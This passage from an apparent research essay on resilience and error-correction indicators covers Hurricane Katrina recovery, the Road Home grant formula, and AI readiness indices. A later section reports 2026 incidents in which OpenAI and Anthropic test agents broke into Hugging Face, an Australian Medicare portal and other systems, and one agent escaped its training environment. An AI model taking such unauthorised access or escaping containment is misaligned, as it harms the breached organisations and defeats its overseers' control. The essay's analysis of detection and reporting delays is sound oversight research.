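Rendall and colleagues estimated that Katrina displaced one in four Black adults in the long term and, on balance, no white adults. Damage again mattered, but so did access to the suburbs. If white working-age residents had suffered the same damage as comparable Black residents, almost a third would have moved to the suburbs, while only 4% of those Black residents did. These estimates assume that without Katrina, people would have moved about as often as they did in the late 1990s.

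Recovery also differed by neighborhood. Lakeview, which was almost entirely white, flooded badly, but many residents rebuilt and some replaced their ranch houses with much larger ones. In the working-class Seventh Ward, nearly a quarter of the houses were vacant in 2020 and the number of children had fallen by more than a third since 2000, according to ProPublica, which investigated the recovery with two local news organizations.

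### How Road Home calculated a grant

Louisiana used federal money to create Road Home, the largest housing recovery program in US history. By March 2011 it had given 117,744 homeowners almost $8 billion to rebuild. The D.C. Circuit's *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* (2011), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the basic formula:

grant = lower of (value before the storm, repair cost) − insurance − FEMA aid − penalty

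The penalty applied to owners without insurance and was 30% of the lower figure, after subtracting FEMA aid. No one could receive more than $150,000. The table shows two houses that each need $120,000 of repairs, with no FEMA aid:

| | House worth $60,000 | House worth $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant before deductions | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Grant after $30,000 of insurance | $30,000 | $90,000 |
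| Repairs still unpaid | $60,000 | $0 |
| Grant without insurance | $42,000 | $84,000 |
| Repairs still unpaid | $78,000 | $36,000 |

The grant for the cheaper house is half as large before deductions, but only a third as large once each owner's $30,000 insurance payment is deducted. Insurance also doesn't help the first owner close the $60,000 gap, because each dollar from the insurer reduces the grant by a dollar.

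Two real cases show the same difference. In Lakeview, Rita Legrand had a house worth $320,000 and a repair estimate of $188,000. Insurance paid $53,000, and a $135,000 grant covered the rest. Cynthia and Charles Heisser of Gentilly Woods, a mostly Black neighborhood, had a similar repair estimate, $190,000, but the program valued their house at $83,000. Their first grant was $32,000. An appeal raised it to about $83,500, which still left them far short, and they didn't move back until 2018.

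The program later corrected part of the problem. In 2007 it added grants of up to $50,000 for owners who earned no more than 80% of the area's median income. With the full amount, an insured low-income owner of the $60,000 house in the table would have been $10,000 short instead of $60,000. In October 2009 Louisiana removed the $50,000 limit, so low-income owners could receive the whole repair cost, up to the overall maximum of $150,000. This change gave 13,361 households another $470 million, or about $35,000 each, according to the *Settlement Agreement* that later ended a lawsuit over the program. But an owner of the same house who earned slightly too much to qualify was still $60,000 short.

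### The lawsuit over the formula

In November 2008, two fair housing groups and five Black homeowners sued Louisiana and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). They argued that the formula discriminated against Black owners, whose houses tended to be worth less than similar ones in white neighborhoods. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* describes an extreme example in which the program valued a house at $1,400, though it would have cost over $150,000 to rebuild.

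The case depended largely on which indicator of fairness to use. The plaintiffs relied on a 2008 study by PolicyLink, a nonprofit that had worked with one of the housing groups. The study measured the *resource gap*, the part of the repair cost left after grants, FEMA aid and insurance. The gap averaged $39,082 for Black recipients and $30,863 for white ones. It was nearly $50,000 for owners whose grants depended on the value of the house, but about $14,000 for those whose grants depended on repair costs. Black recipients nonetheless received larger grants on average. A household with little insurance may get a larger grant and still have a larger gap.

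A district judge found in 2010 that the plaintiffs could probably make an initial case of discrimination, but the appeals court disagreed in 2011. It noted that the study was from before the $50,000 limit was lifted, which cast doubt on the gap. Two of the three judges also rejected the resource gap as a measure. They objected that it depended on the size of a person's former house, not on an equal need for housing, and made insured owners look as if the government had favored them. The third judge agreed with the outcome only because the evidence was out of date.

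Road Home existed to help people repair their own homes and move back in, so the unpaid part of the repair bill is a more relevant measure than the size of the grant. The objection about house size would be persuasive if the program had instead promised everyone equal housing.

The parties settled in July 2011, with neither defendant admitting liability. Louisiana set aside up to $62 million for owners in four parishes whose grants had been limited by low house values and who still hadn't been able to repair their homes and move back. The figures in HUD's *Approximately 1,300 homeowners in four parishes to receive $62 million* (2011) work out to about $48,000 per household. ProPublica later found that fewer than 500 people were paid. Claims Journal's *$62M Louisiana Road Home Settlement* (2011) reports that the settlement left out about 5,000 households that had already moved back, including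 two of the plaintiffs, even if they had used up their savings or taken out new mortgages to do so. The state itself estimated that limiting grants by house value had cost 25,000 New Orleans owners $1.2 billion. The settlement fund was about 5% of that amount.

### Testing the resource gap again

ProPublica and its partners later obtained Louisiana's records and analyzed 91,771 rebuilding grants. This was a good test of the rejected measure, because a different team applied it to far more data, including the additional grants that PolicyLink's study had missed. They calculated the share of repair costs that remained unpaid:

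| New Orleans areas | Repairs unpaid | Average salary needed to pay for them |
|---|---|---|
| Median income of $15,000 or less | 30% | More than 43 months |
| Median income above $75,000 | 20% | Less than 8 months |

The additional grants raised the share of damage covered in the city's lower-income, nonwhite areas from about 51% to about 70%. But even the poorest white areas had a larger share covered, and the gap between rich and poor areas was similar across the state. ProPublica overstates the appeals court's opinion when it says the court had ruled that any gap was gone, but the analysis does show that the court's doubts about the gap were largely mistaken.

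The gap between poor and rich areas depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. The unpaid share was 1.5 times as large in the poorest areas as in the richest, but residents of the poorest areas would have had to work more than five times as long to pay for it. An indicator of recovery should probably include this working time, since it better reflects whether a household can finish the repairs.

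The state disputed the analysis, which also has limits. The reporters had income and race data for areas, not for individual owners. They did not follow households to check whether those with larger gaps were less likely to return, so the measure has been tested more for consistency than for criterion validity. It also leaves out renters, who made up more than half of the city's households before the storm.

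### The critique from social theory

Cote and Nightingale (2012), in *Resilience Thinking Meets Social Theory*, argue that researchers were wrong to apply ecological ideas of resilience to society without asking whose knowledge and values they were using. They see power and competing values as part of how a social-ecological system works, not as outside disturbances. In New Orleans, for example, segregation and house appraisals helped determine who was flooded and who could rebuild. A model that treated the flood as an outside shock to a single community would leave this out.

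Meerow and Newell (2016), in *Urban Resilience for Whom, What, When, Where, and Why?*, turned such concerns into questions that planners and residents should settle together. Each of them changes the result in New Orleans:

| Question | Choice in New Orleans |
|---|---|
| For whom? | Today's residents, or everyone who lived there before Katrina |
| Of what? | Houses, jobs, or neighborhoods and their ties |
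| When? | The first year, or the next flood |
| Where? | The city, or the whole metropolitan area |
| Why? | To restore the old city, or to make it safer and fairer |

The "where" question affects how we count the white residents who moved to the suburbs. Their departure reduced the city's population, but Rendall and colleagues did not count them as displaced because they stayed in the metropolitan area.

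The "when" question matters for a second Road Home grant, which paid owners to raise their houses above future floods. Some owners who were short of money spent the grant on repairs, and ProPublica reported that Louisiana sued about 3,500 of them. HUD's *State of Louisiana Reach Agreement to Free 3,300 Louisianans* (2023) announced that the state would drop its claims. An owner who repaired her house instead of raising it counts as recovered today, but the house may flood again in the next storm.

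Another criticism is that praising people for their resilience makes them responsible for harm that others caused or failed to prevent. Tracie Washington, a civil rights lawyer in New Orleans, objected to being called resilient because she thought it gave others permission to hurt her community again. Resilience indices can have a similar flaw. Lynette Boutte, who owns a beauty salon in the Seventh Ward, says she received nothing from Road Home and rebuilt over nearly a decade with help from relatives and church volunteers. An index would count this help as social capital, although she needed it partly because public aid had failed.

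Resilience researchers have two main replies. One is that they have added equity to their frameworks. The Adaptive Capacity Wheel has a criterion for it, and Abel and colleagues included fairness in their proposals for the Goulburn-Broken. The other is that resilience is a descriptive concept, so calling a system resilient doesn't mean it ought to persist. *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) pointed out that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient.

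I think the second reply works for the concept but not for most indices. Once an index ranks places from worse to better, its builders have decided what should persist. Adding equity as one criterion among many doesn't solve this, because a city can offset a low equity score with better levees.

### Who chooses the indicator, and who can contest it

A recovery index for New Orleans should therefore report results by group alongside the citywide average, and it should track former residents as well as current ones. It should also state who benefits from a higher score, because an improvement such as better levees helps the people who live behind them but not those who could never afford to return.

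Someone also has to choose what to measure. In the coastal studies that Espinoza Córdova and colleagues reviewed, what an assessment emphasized depended in large part on the researchers and their theories. Louisiana's use of house values came out of negotiations with Congress and the White House, where officials wanted to limit the cost. ProPublica could not establish who first suggested it. Some people who later opposed the formula had not foreseen its effects, and a PolicyLink representative even praised the housing plan in April 2006.

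This is a good reason to let people challenge an indicator after it is in use. Melanie Ehrlich, the founder of a residents' group, asked in October 2006 that owners be allowed to choose between house value and repair cost. A board member of the state's recovery authority replied that there was neither time nor money to change the limit. He later took her complaint to HUD, which let the state include the value of the land but kept the limit. Low-income owners got full relief from the limit three years after her request, and some of the others got a settlement almost two years after that. HUD has since stopped letting states use its disaster grants to compensate owners for their losses, so house values no longer determine this aid.

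## AI readiness indices and the AI agent incidents of 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the consultancy Oxford Insights score nearly every country on its readiness for AI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of a technology company and an Australian government agency. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing and training the agents. People then had to notice the error, work out who was responsible and repair it. Researchers can date this response almost to the day, which they could not do for most fisheries or flood agencies.

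### The IMF's index

The AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and describes them as of 2023. The IMF put it online in June 2024, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024), and last revised it that December. The documentation, the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, lists 29 entries in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Broadband subscriptions, secure servers, postal reliability |
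| Human capital and labor market policies | 11 | Science graduates, digital skills, retraining, social protection |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, credit to companies, tariffs |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | How well the law adapts to digital businesses; government effectiveness and accountability |

The IMF rescales each indicator to between 0 and 1 with the minimum-maximum formula, averages the indicators in each dimension, then averages the four dimensions. If both entries for regulation count equally, each makes up 12.5% of the total. Each infrastructure entry, such as the number of fixed telephone lines, makes up 2.5%.

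Singapore scored highest at 0.80, followed by Denmark at 0.78 and the United States at 0.77. The IMF advises against using the index for rankings because several indicators come from perception surveys. News outlets rank countries with it anyway. For example, NDTV's *International Monetary Fund maps 174 countries artificial intelligence readiness* ranked India 72nd.

### Oxford Insights' index

Oxford Insights scores 195 governments in its Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, whereas earlier editions were about how ready it was to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition averaged 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public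 sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

The six pillars don't seem to be weighted equally. China ranks 8th and Denmark 11th, even though China's pillar scores average 77.2 and Denmark's 80.0. China scores higher than Denmark only on infrastructure and on development and diffusion, so these two pillars must carry extra weight.

Oxford Insights published this edition in December 2025 with incorrect scores and replaced it in January. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the country had climbed to 49th. In the corrected version it was 43rd, a difference of six places, almost as large as the seven-place gain first reported for the year.

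### Adopting AI or correcting harm from it

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, separates the capacity to adopt AI from the capacity to adapt to the disruption it brings. He thinks Oxford's index measures mainly adoption and the IMF's mainly adaptation, but the IMF describes the focus of its index as preparedness for adoption. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) also classes both as indices of development and adoption rather than governance and responsibility.

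I think the IMF is right about its own index. Retraining and social protection would help workers who lose their jobs to AI, and an accountable government may be quicker to admit a mistake. But none of the 29 entries records whether anyone has to report an AI incident or how long the authorities take to act on a report.

Oxford's resilience pillar comes closer, because it covers monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety. But much of the evidence for this comes from policy documents. In sub-Saharan Africa, 13 countries commit in their AI strategies to monitoring risks, though only four describe a detailed method for assessing them. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index" by publishing strategies and setting up showcase institutions.

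He also found a correlation of 0.93 between the IMF's scores and those of an earlier Oxford edition, while the average correlation among seven AI indices was only 0.33. As with the national climate indices, the high correlation is weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

Nobody appears to have tested either index against outcomes. The IMF recalculated its scores with principal component analysis and got equivalent results, which shows only that the choice of weights matters little. World Bank researchers looked for countries that score better than their economic structure would predict, but this treats the score as the outcome. A fair test of the IMF's index would check whether its 2023 scores predict how many firms use AI a few years later, after accounting for income. Testing whether either index predicts how well countries correct mistakes would require data on mistakes, and little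 existed before 2026.

### Five errors and who noticed them

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on August 26. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, the outside reports put the number of agents in the attack at about 700.

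The Australian case began earlier but became known later. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and copied non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The table includes three other cases. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. OpenAI found another Australian case and one in its own training.

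| Incident | Error | First to notice | Attribution | Disclosure | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | OpenAI, July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16; full reports August 26 | OpenAI contained the agents from July 20 |
| Three organizations | From April | Anthropic, in July | Same review | July 30 | Pause in riskier tests and training |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, August 11 | Same review | Agency told September 10 | Agency began securing the portal by September 14 |
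| New South Wales parks service | June | OpenAI, September 29 | Same review | State told October 1, public October 2 | State investigation |
| OpenAI training run | September 20 | OpenAI, within minutes | Immediate | By September 25 | OpenAI stopped the run |

The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the information about the pause comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

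Developers were the first to notice four of the five incidents, a victim was the first to notice the other, and regulators were first in none. The developers found three of their four by searching old records after the Hugging Face breach, so Hugging Face's alertness may have helped uncover errors elsewhere. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* suggests that it did at Anthropic, which reviewed more than 140,000 test runs.

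OpenAI also missed a warning, which is easy to overlook because of the order in which the incidents were discovered. The agent entered the Medicare portal 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had noticed the entry in June, it would have had about three weeks to tighten its controls, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

### Where the 84 days went

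Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government about the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. (In Australian time, the access occurred early on June 19, which makes the total 83 days.) OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access and another 30 to report it, and these two delays had different causes.

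The second delay was a choice, or at least had no technical cause. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1, but the company did not raise the access, which it had known about for three weeks. It eventually wrote to an address where the public reports security flaws. On September 16 it published a framework for reporting misbehaving models that included six cases but did not mention the Australian one.

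The government was slow as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline hour by hour, using emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The message arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the message arrived.

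A daily check may be too slow for this kind of problem. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone finding a security flaw and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, another attacker could have used the flaw three times before anyone at the agency read the email. The Gulf of Maine had the same temporal mismatch, but over years rather than hours.

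A 2024 audit had already pointed to the weakness. The Australian National Audit Office examined how Services Australia managed cyber incidents and rated the arrangements only "partly effective", as Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported. The agency accepted ten recommendations. Oxford Insights gave Australia 82.94 for resilience, the fourth-highest score in the world. The audit was a better guide to how the agency would cope, but this is only one case. The auditors also gave the same grade to the only other agency they examined, so the grade could not have shown which of the two was more likely to have trouble.

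OpenAI reported the next Australian case two days after learning of it, down from 30 days. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* reports that the company learned on a Tuesday in late September that an agent had collected non-public fire statistics from the New South Wales parks service, and told the authorities that Thursday. But the agent had accessed the data in June, so discovery took at least 91 days.

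Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He credited this monitoring for the quick notice to New South Wales, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). If he meant the parks case, monitoring can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI found that case in a wider investigation of past activity.

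### Remedies and what happened after them

OpenAI took its first corrective steps within weeks. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and promised better isolated test environments, less internet access and more monitoring.

On September 20 an agent in a training run again got out of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. California's attorney general describes the episode in a lawsuit against OpenAI, summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. According to the complaint, which no court has yet tested, OpenAI detected the behavior within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. Detection was much faster than the 54 days for the Medicare portal,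 and nearly all the remaining delay was in acting on the alarm.

By September 25, OpenAI had paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

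Outside investigations began quickly but have changed few rules so far. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. California sued OpenAI on November 16, seeking a court order requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

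Existing law fits these errors badly. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so experts doubt that it applies, although a Commission official argued that it could apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. In Australia, the agent apparently broke no current law. Nobody had formally reported a crime, so the police had not opened an investigation. These are functional mismatches because lawmakers wrote the rules for products and human offenders, but an unreleased model caused the harm.

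Australia has gone furthest toward closing the gap. On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. Both said they would welcome being required to report them.

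That duty does not exist yet. The recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation comes with no rule or start date. In September a minister hoped to introduce AI safety bills before the end of the year, but by November the government planned to introduce them in 2027. The government also kept the review's findings secret, so outsiders can't check what it learned about its own delays.

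### Using response time as an indicator

Response time is most useful when researchers split it into parts. A single figure of 84 days would not show that OpenAI later cut its reporting delay by 93% but was still finding errors from June in September.

Detection times need particular care because, when a company finds errors by searching old records, the time depends on when it searched. In OpenAI's August review, the detection time for an error on June 18 was 54 days. It would have been 10 days for the same error on August 1, even if OpenAI's monitoring had been equally poor on both days.

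The errors that nobody has found are a bigger problem. Suppose a company's agents make ten errors on June 30. By October 1 it has found five of them, after an average of 54 days, and that is the figure it will report. The other five have already lasted 93 days each, so the true average for all ten must be above 73 days. The reported average becomes more misleading as the company misses more errors, so reports should state how thoroughly the company searched as well as how quickly it responded.

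Errors can also stay out of the public record after someone has found them. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. Not all of these were successful attacks, but anyone studying the public cases would see at most about a third of the incidents.

Evaluators inside the companies could help estimate what is missing. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents and evaluators, searching separately, find 15, of which 10 are on the company's list. The company caught 10 of the evaluators' 15, or two-thirds, so its own 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total:

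estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they have found 25 incidents, which leaves about five that both missed. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If some incidents leave few traces, both searches will tend to miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

The evaluators would need access to nearly everything, because a small sample would probably miss the incidents. Anthropic had three cases in 140,000 runs, so someone who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one.

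People also have to agree on what counts as an error. OpenAI's agents visited other Australian government websites in June, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called those interactions "entirely normal". The Australian broadcaster ABC later reported that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying different ways to get data from one of the agencies. Whether this belongs in the table depends on whether a failed attempt counts as an incident. The table can also easily miss successful prevention. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the best correction of the year, but it has no response time because the model was never publicly released.

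The five incidents in the table involve only two companies, both American, and most of the public evidence about government response comes from one country. This is far too little evidence to measure how well a civilization corrects itself. The errors were also unusually easy to correct, because OpenAI and Anthropic could go back through months of records of what their agents had done, and hardly anyone defended the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare once they were known. If a society came to depend on AI in a harmful way, there might be no log to search, and many people could have good reasons to deny that anything was wrong.

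## What the cases share, and whether the indicators transfer to AI

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few to test an indicator, so most of the evidence has to come from the older cases. It varies a great deal in quality:

| Case | What researchers measured | Outcome | Evidence | Main way the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | Ostrom's design principles | Success or failure | Moderate: strong associations in 77 cases, but the same author usually described both rules and results | A commons may last because it never faced a new problem |
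| River basins | Dispersed power and coordination | Experts' ratings of responses to climate change | Weak: fewer than 30 basins | Good coordination is already part of the definition |
| Gulf of Maine | Fit between institutions and ecosystems | Decline of fish stocks | Weak: plausible histories, few tests | The same difference in area can be harmless or ruinous |
| Salmon and reefs | Correlation, redundancy, modularity | Stability or collapse | Fairly strong: decades of counts and two experiments | Backups can share a weakness |
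| Goulburn-Broken | Thresholds, ability to transform | Later events in the region | Weak: one region, and most "known" thresholds needed revision | Successful adaptation can postpone a necessary change |
| Flood policy | Depth of learning | Change in practice | Weak: three countries | Workshops can multiply while practice stays the same |
| Public institutions | 22 criteria for rules | None | Untested | An average can hide one crippling weakness |
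| Nations | Development, governance, preparedness | Deaths from disasters and COVID-19 | Mixed | The score may mostly reflect income |
| US counties | Resilience and vulnerability indices | Losses, deaths, aid, recovery | Mixed: large samples, weak predictions | Aid records also reflect people's ability to apply |
| New Orleans | Housing damage, unpaid repair costs | Residents' return | Good for damage, untested for unpaid costs | A citywide average leaves out people who never came back |
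| AI incidents | Readiness scores, response times | Five errors in 2026 | Very weak: two companies | Errors that nobody has found make the response look faster |

The better indicators describe how people, or parts of a system, affect one another. The presence of monitors who answered to users seemed to distinguish successful commons from failed ones better than the presence of monitors in general. Counting California's rivers did not show that their salmon populations had begun to rise and fall together, and counting river authorities can't show whether they listen to each other. Many indices are still counts of this kind.

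There are exceptions in both directions. The community flood resilience tool is largely an inventory, yet communities with higher scores suffered less harm when floods came. The interstate lobster commission had good feedback but still repealed its own remedy.

Indicators tend to be more weakly associated with outcomes when someone else measured the outcome. Whether monitors answered to users accounts for about 62% of the variation in success among 38 commons (0.79 squared), but the same author usually judged both the monitoring and the success. The best national statistic accounts for about 15% of the variation in disaster deaths, and the equations for US counties account for 4–10% of the variation in losses. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since a commons fails over years and a hailstorm lasts an hour. Still, I expect an indicator of AI governance to look best in studies where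 its designers also judge the results.

Hardly any of the tests looked directly at how mistakes are corrected. Researchers compared scores with deaths, losses and recovery, but nobody scored a group of institutions in advance and then timed how long each took to notice and repair a mistake.

### Why the mechanisms could transfer

A groundwater threshold can't be applied to AI, but some mechanisms in these cases don't depend on water or fish. People can't correct an error without feedback that reveals it. A monitor whose salary depends on the people he watches has a reason to overlook problems. A backup helps only if it survives whatever broke the original. People who notice a problem but can't change the rules, like the lobster fishers who find cod in their traps, can at most report it.

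In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) borrow climate policy's distinction between cutting emissions and adapting to warming. For AI, the first corresponds to limiting which systems companies build and release, and the second to reducing the harm from systems that people already have. Bernardi and colleagues expect limits to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

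They divide adaptation into avoiding, defending and remedying. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving him access to secret files. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping employees' contact details private. It can defend itself by training them to recognize such emails and by letting very few of them open the files. It can prepare a remedy by storing false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen. If AI-generated lies distort an election, the remedy in an extreme case is to hold it again, as Germany and Malawi have done for other reasons.

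Society also has to repeat a three-step cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, and then carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience, though it is closer to what climate researchers call adaptive capacity. Their framework is conceptual, and they make no claims about the merits of particular measures. But it shows what a readiness index can miss. A national AI strategy belongs to the second step, so a government could publish a new one every year without completing the cycle.

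In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) concluded that Ostrom's principles, with some changes, also largely apply to global resources and the risks of emerging technologies. By his count, six of the eight apply, including participation, accountable monitors and graduated sanctions. Rules that fit local conditions possibly apply, and clear boundaries do not. Stern also wanted monitors to be independent of the heaviest users, who have the best data but also a reason to underreport. He added four principles: invest in science, combine it with public deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution.

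This is a reasoned judgement, not a test, and its drawback is that clear boundaries around users and rules that fit local conditions, which are among the best-supported principles, are also the hardest to transfer. Boundaries may still be more practical for AI than for the atmosphere. Nearly everyone burns fuel, but Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that only 29 organizations had trained a model with more computing power than GPT-3. A register of them is feasible, though someone would have to keep moving the cutoff as training gets cheaper.

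### There is only one civilization

Ostrom could compare commons that succeeded with commons that failed, but as Stern points out, people can't learn from other places when there is only one planet. A civilization's own survival is also weak evidence that it can correct its mistakes. With a 1% chance each year of a disaster it can't correct, it has a 74% chance of getting through thirty years without one, and with a 0.1% chance each year, it has a 97% chance. Thirty years without such a disaster therefore hardly distinguishes these two levels of risk, even though one is ten times the other.

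But companies, agencies and countries make mistakes separately and often, so researchers can test indicators on them. Fixed standards, like those of the flood resilience tool, also don't require a second civilization for comparison. This answers the objection for errors that stay within one company or country, but not for failures that arise because companies or countries depend on each other. A hundred banks could each have a good record of correcting their own mistakes and still fail together because they all rely on the same faulty model.

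### Can institutions keep up?

Governments have to know enough about a risk to choose a response and have enough control to carry it out. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a tension between the two. Early on, nobody may know what harm a technology will do, and by the time people find out, many of them may depend on it. The faster the technology spreads, the worse this problem gets. Suppose a government needs two years to write a rule for AI agents. If the number of agents doubles every year, there will be four times as many when the rule takes effect, compared with 64 times as many if it doubles every four months.

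A new technology doesn't always bring unfamiliar dangers, though. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, risk management has tended to work better where people understand how the harm happens, even if the technology is new. Security engineers already know a lot about how intruders, human or AI, get into databases. Institutions can also write emergency rules in advance, as Valencia's farmers did for droughts, and companies can release a system in stages so that others have time to prepare.

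None of this helps much with harm that nobody can trace. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI often contributes to harm indirectly, and that societies took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood.

### When the people who correct errors lose influence

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that relies on income tax needs citizens who work, and a company needs employees, who can go on strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence without a sudden takeover. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, and citizens would lose much of their leverage even if elections were still held on schedule.

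The usual checks might not help. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens who have lost their jobs, but those citizens would then depend on the state for income, which would give the state power over them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. This is a problem for any indicator of correction, because institutions could correct errors faster than ever while most people lost their say over what counts as an error.

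In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process. I think he is right to expect serious opposition. But he doesn't show that it would win, since strikes and boycotts work through the same dependence on human labor and spending that AI could remove. People have a better chance of succeeding if they object while employers and governments still need them.

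Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence with indicators such as labor's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They acknowledge that researchers often have no external reference point for how well a system serves people. Labor's share of income has stayed at about 60% in the United States for over a century. A fall could mean that people are losing influence, or that they own more stock and choose to work less. It would be more worrying if people were also losing their ability to change decisions.

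### Shared models and shared mistakes

Using one AI system to check another helps only if the checker catches errors the other misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

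Kim and colleagues also simulated job markets in which up to 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company, so buying from more companies did not solve the problem. Copies of a single model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The variance formula for salmon populations also gives about 1.4 when applied to the copies'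 average error correlation of 0.68.

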